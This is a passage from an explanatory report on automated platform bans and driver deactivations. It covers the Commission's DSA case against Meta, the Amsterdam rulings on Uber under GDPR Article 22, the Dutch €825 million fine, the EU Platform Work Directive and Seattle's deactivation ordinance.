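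The advertising part of the Commission's case against Meta could lead to more wrongful bans. On December 3, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If it confirms that view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion on its 2025 revenue. Meta's easiest response would be to lower the threshold at which its software treats an account as fraudulent. The Commission has suggested verifying advertisers and giving human reviewers more training and resources, both of which would reduce the risk of wrongful bans.

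### Courts and the best-practice talks

Users can sue in national courts, which can apply the Act directly, without waiting for the Commission. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch user whose account X had made harder to find after he shared criticism of a proposed EU law on child abuse material. The court held that X had broken its duty to give reasons under Article 17 by not giving him a proper explanation, though he won almost no money.

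A second Dutch case shows that courts can impose serious penalties. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how easily users could choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. An appeal court upheld the order against Meta on March 10, 2026, and doubled the maximum penalty for disobeying it to €10 million, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Although the case concerned feeds, a group could ask a court for a similar order on appeals if it could prove that a platform was using software alone to refuse them.

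An outside ruling can help a user in court if it explains why the platform was wrong. A default decision is much less useful because it shows only that the platform sent nothing. A judge, unlike the Appeals Centre, can often order a company to produce its evidence.

Platforms, certified bodies, national regulators and the Commission spent 2026 discussing best practices for outside disputes. The Appeals Centre and its allies want platforms to supply the content, mention the outside bodies in every notice, and report whether they carried out each ruling. The talks don't appear to have produced published standards by early December. If platforms agreed to send the evidence for account bans, the Appeals Centre could review thousands of cases that it now decides by default. Requiring platforms to explain each refusal to follow a ruling would also help, because a user could take that explanation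 to a judge.

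## Removal of drivers and couriers by work platforms

The Digital Services Act doesn't specify how much a person must do when deciding a user's appeal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced a similar question under the EU's data protection law, after Uber removed several drivers from its app. Two Uber employees had approved each removal, but the court held that Uber hadn't shown their approval to be much more than a formality.

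Work platforms call the removal of a driver or courier a deactivation. It can be temporary or permanent, and the worker earns nothing through the app while it lasts. The EU and Seattle have both passed laws that require a person to be involved in deactivations. Most banned Facebook users can't count on a person being involved before they appeal, and perhaps not even then.

### From a flag to a lost income

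Uber's fraud software checked drivers against dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, a note on the Amsterdam case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Suspicious behavior included taking unnecessary detours that inflated a fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A driver who goes around a closed road can leave much the same GPS trace as one who is inflating the fare.

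Platforms can also remove drivers for low ratings. Suppose a platform removes anyone whose average over the last 100 trips falls below 4.6 stars. A driver with 89 five-star ratings and 11 one-star ratings averages 4.56 and would be removed. Some of those 11 passengers may have had a frightening ride, while others may have been annoyed by traffic or disliked the driver's accent.

Many apps also ask workers for a selfie and compare it with the photo on file. This catches people who rent their accounts to someone who hasn't passed a background check. But if the software wrongly rejects one in 1,000 selfies taken by the real account holder, a courier who takes one a day for 250 working days has a 22 percent chance of at least one false rejection. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, sued Uber Eats for discrimination after he failed face checks and lost his account. Britain's equality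 regulator supported him, and Uber settled in 2024. Uber maintained that the face checks weren't the reason he lost access and that people review such cases.

Unlike a fine, a deactivation has no fixed cost. The Laurel Oak driver owed at most $125. A courier who normally earns €100 a day loses €1,400 during a two-week suspension, even if the platform then clears her. Permanent removal is closer to dismissal, since it ends that income altogether, and she can't take years of good ratings to another app. It can also affect other jobs. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that Abdifatah Abdalla, a British driver whom Uber accused of fraud, said he also lost his work with two other apps, Kapten and Bolt. He was still better off than a construction worker who loses a job and employer-provided housing on the same day.

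*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared, so roughly one respondent in seven was deactivated and then cleared. The share among all drivers could be lower, because people with a grievance have more reason to answer a survey.

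### Four drivers and a risk team in Kraków

With help from the App Drivers & Couriers Union, four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. Uber had told each of them that it was closing their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.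 Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

Uber replied that its decisions weren't solely automated. It said the software only flagged suspected fraud, and two members of its operational risk team then had to agree that there was fraud. Internal rules required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in March 2021, according to WageIndicator's case summary *March 2021*. A few weeks earlier, the same court had ordered Uber to reinstate Abdalla and five other drivers, but Uber hadn't appeared to defend that case, so nobody had tested its account of the risk team.

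On April 4, 2023, the Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber said its team in Kraków, Poland, investigated every case by hand. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court therefore found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act."

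The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation. The court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

Uber also had to explain its decisions to the three drivers who won. It had refused because the information might help drivers evade its fraud checks and help competitors copy them. The court accepted that a company can protect trade secrets, but ruled that it cannot withhold everything to do so. According to Metikoš's commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), Uber had to disclose in general terms the factors behind each decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

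The court decided two related cases on the same day. In one, six drivers asked Uber how it matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their average ratings. In the other, three drivers asked Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, about its "fraud probability score" and the earnings profile it kept on each driver, among other things. The court granted most of these requests too. In 2021, the district court had already ordered Ola to explain a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), that was the first time a Dutch court had recognized a right to such an explanation.

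Uber was slow to give the drivers their explanations even after they won. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber still hadn't complied in the cases of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). At that rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of delay. The drivers got this money because Uber had withheld information, regardless of how much work they had lost.

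### Time, information and authority

The two Amsterdam courts considered the same two-person review and reached opposite conclusions. The district court accepted that two employees made the final decision, while the appeal court asked what those employees had done. The appeal court's question is better, because any company can hire someone to approve automated decisions without reviewing them.

European privacy regulators set a similar standard in guidelines that Metikoš cites, under which the reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision. A manager can undermine that authority without formally removing it, for example by scoring reviewers on speed or treating every disagreement with the software as an error.

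Reviewers also need information that the software didn't use. If a reviewer sees only that a driver triggered a rule against detours, she can confirm that the trip was longer than usual, but not that the driver was cheating. A road closure notice or the driver's own account could settle that question. An interview is therefore good evidence of real review, but not proof, since a company could hold one after making up its mind.

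The time a reviewer spends on a case is easier to measure. Replaying a disputed trip on a map and reading the driver's messages takes several minutes, so a reviewer who closes a case in 30 seconds probably hasn't done either.

A second reviewer helps only if she works independently. Suppose each reviewer would uphold 40 percent of false flags. If both must agree before Uber removes a driver, and neither knows what the other thinks, they will uphold 16 percent of false flags. If the second always copies the first, they will uphold 40 percent, the same as one reviewer alone.

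A regulator could test human review by adding accusations it knows to be false to the reviewers' queue. This would reveal more than counting how often reviewers overrule the software, since a low count, like a low reversal rate on appeal, can result from careless review. If reviewers upheld most of the planted cases, the company could not credibly defend its review process.

The appeal court held that the right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber interviewed was entitled to less information than the others. Under this reading, a company could use software for nearly all of a decision and add just enough human work to escape Article 22, without having to explain to the worker how the software works. Metikoš criticizes this reading and prefers that of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation of a decision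 that wasn't fully automated.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA* that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that Uber's staff almost always followed could count as an automated decision, even if an employee gave the final approval to remove a driver.

### The €825 million fine

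In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the same article. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by its French counterpart, CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human involvement in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the system.

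Uber has appealed. It told ABC News (*Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026) that it dropped the policies years ago and now offers human review and appeals. It also told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent removals. The regulator disputes that last claim for removals over low ratings. The appeal court's 2023 ruling shows how both sides may be describing the same process sincerely but defining human review differently.

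Uber considers the fine disproportionate partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of them. But the count of 126 covers only one of five years and leaves out everyone Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud. The regulator also set the fine in relation to Uber's size, and it amounts to about a week of Uber's revenue. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that it equals about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover, less than half of the 4 percent maximum.

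The drivers get none of the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

In a Dutch collective action, Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* argues that Article 22 applies beyond deactivation and also forbids Uber to set drivers' pay or allocate trips by software alone. A platform can punish workers by offering them less work instead of closing their accounts. A court in Bologna, Italy, found in 2020 that Deliveroo's system had done this to couriers who missed shifts because they were sick or on strike.

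### What the Platform Work Directive requires

In 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831), which is best known for presuming that people whose work an app controls are employees unless the company proves otherwise. Its articles on automated management also protect self-employed people. That matters for Uber's Dutch drivers because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined in January 2026 to treat them all as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026).

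| Article | What the platform must do | Effect on a case like the four drivers' |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or identify a worker by searching a database of faces | Little, though selfie checks against a worker's own photo can probably continue |
| 9 | Explain in writing which systems it uses, their main parameters and relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account | Drivers would get much of what they sued for when they start work |
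| 10 | Leave any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account to a human being, and employ trained staff who can override the software | Uber could not suspend a driver automatically, even briefly |
| 11 | Give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks | A message that mentions only "fraud" would probably fall short |
| 24 | Answer to data protection authorities, which can impose fines as high as those under the GDPR | A regulator could act without waiting for a driver to sue |

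Article 10 also protects reviewers from dismissal or discipline for overruling the software, which addresses the problem of reviewers who have formal authority but can't use it in practice. It is vaguer about how much time they should have, requiring "sufficient" staff but setting no minimum time for each case.

Article 11 closes the gap that Metikoš identified because it applies to decisions that software supports as well as those it makes, so a platform can't avoid explaining a removal by involving a person in the decision. If a decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation. The article doesn't entitle the worker to a copy of the GPS trace or the passenger's complaint. To get these, she would have to request her personal data under the GDPR or ask a court to order the platform to disclose its evidence.

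EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labor laws.

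Workers have much less protection when their government is late in writing a directive into national law. A directive binds states, so a courier in Berlin generally can't use it against a private company until Germany passes a law to implement it. Until then, judges should interpret existing German law in line with the directive where they can. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a government for being late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay on a directive protecting whistleblowers. The courier can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly everywhere in the EU.

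### Seattle's deactivation ordinance

A Seattle law limiting when platforms can remove couriers and other app-based workers took effect on January 1, 2025. Ride-hailing drivers are covered by a 2022 Washington state law instead. As the judge explains in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (Clifton, 2026), the Seattle ordinance forbids "unwarranted deactivations." To deactivate a worker, a company needs a reason connected to safe and efficient operations, and it has to investigate fairly and apply its policy consistently.

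Under Seattle's law, a company must usually give the worker 14 days' notice, though it can act at once for egregious misconduct. It must hand over the records it relied on and have a person review the deactivation. The worker can then challenge the decision inside the company. The law also bars deactivations based solely on a number derived from customers' overall ratings, according to Courthouse News' *Uber, Instacart fail in bid to block Seattle gig worker protections*. A courier with 11 one-star ratings in 100 could still lose her account, but the company would have to find out what those customers complained about.

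Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart sued in 2024, arguing that Seattle's ordinance violates the First Amendment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) filed a brief supporting them, which objected to the city forcing businesses to announce policies and make disclosures. On March 4, 2026, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Lose Appeal to Block Seattle Gig Worker Law* (2026), the majority held that the law regulates companies' conduct rather than their speech, and that even if it did regulate speech, it would face only the looser test for commercial speech.

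The companies asked the court to reconsider, and Seattle opposed the request in June (Morse, 2026, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*). No result appears to have been reported since. The March ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit could continue.

It is too early to know how many couriers the law has helped. Companies have had to send records to the city every quarter since July 2025, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, but the city doesn't seem to have published totals for complaints or reinstatements. The office also can't rule on whether a deactivation was unwarranted until June 2027 under the ordinance as passed, though workers can sue before then.

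| Check | Courier in Estonia under the EU directive | Courier in Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | A notice with reasons, usually 14 days ahead |
| Evidence | Her personal data on request, but no automatic right to the whole file | The records the company relied on |
| Human decision | A person must decide, even on a suspension | A person must review the deactivation |
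| Independent review | A court or the data protection authority | A court, or the city's labor office on some duties |
| Remedy | A correction within two weeks, or compensation | Reinstatement by the company, or relief from a court |

Seattle's law entitles workers to more of the evidence than EU law does, but EU law is stricter about who makes the decision. A 2024 Colorado law requires ride-hailing companies to publish their deactivation policies and give drivers a way to ask for reconsideration, but it limits the reasons for removal less than Seattle's does.

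### Passenger safety, fraud and cost

Platforms' best argument for removing drivers quickly is passenger safety. Uber's US safety report for 2021 and 2022 lists about 2,700 reports of the most serious kinds of sexual assault, with both drivers and passengers among the accused. No platform should keep sending passengers to a driver accused of rape while it waits out a notice period, and Seattle's exception for egregious misconduct lets platforms act without waiting. The EU's rule is more demanding because a person has to make even an emergency suspension, so platforms need staff on duty at all hours. Uber already has people handling safety reports around the clock, but a small delivery company may find this hard.

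Safety is a weaker argument for the Uber practices at issue in the Amsterdam cases, which were about fraud and low ratings. If a platform suspects that a driver took a long route to add €12 to a fare, it can withhold the €12 while it investigates and let the driver keep working. A pattern of fake trips or a stolen identity would justify stronger action, but there seems to be no public figure for how many of Uber's fraud flags are correct. A high figure would help Uber's case more than anything else.

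Uber's concern about revealing its fraud rules is reasonable. A driver who knew that the software flagged detours of more than 20 percent could keep his detours just below that. The appeal court's compromise solves most of this problem because a company can tell a driver that route length and canceled trips counted against him without disclosing the exact thresholds.

The time needed for human review depends on how many workers a platform removes. If two people had each spent an hour on each of the 126 drivers Uber deactivated for low ratings in 2021, the reviews would have taken 252 hours, or a little over six weeks of one employee's time. Uber argues that it removed few drivers, but this also means it could easily have reviewed their cases. Fraud flags and failed selfies are presumably far more common, but a platform could let software ask for a second selfie and bring in a person only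 when it is about to suspend someone.

### Why workers got more than residents or users

European employment law has long required employers to justify dismissals, so it was a fairly small step for lawmakers to treat an app's deactivation of a courier as something similar. They had no equivalent model for the closing of an Instagram account. Legislators can also tell homeowners to vote out a board that fines them, but they can't tell couriers to do the same because couriers have no vote at Uber.

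Workers were also better organized than property owners, who usually fight a $100 ticket alone. A union backed the Amsterdam drivers, and a French human rights group brought the 171 complaints that led to the fine. Governments had money at stake too. Platforms that wrongly treat employees as self-employed cost public budgets up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions, according to a European Commission estimate that Simet and Bacciarelli cite.

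In the United States, the First Amendment and Section 230 are bigger obstacles to regulating Meta's bans than to regulating deactivations of drivers and couriers. The Ninth Circuit did not regard cutting off a courier as speech, and a company that removes someone for late deliveries isn't acting as a publisher.

Dependence on an account only partly explains who gets protection. An employer in Seattle can usually dismiss a warehouse worker without giving a reason, even though she may need her job more than a weekend courier needs an account. Camille Hanson's English-teaching business depended on Facebook and Instagram, but the Platform Work Directive wouldn't have covered her even if Portugal had implemented it on time, because Meta doesn't organize her work. She would have to argue under Article 22 of the GDPR that losing the accounts affected her as seriously as losing the Uber app affects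 a driver.
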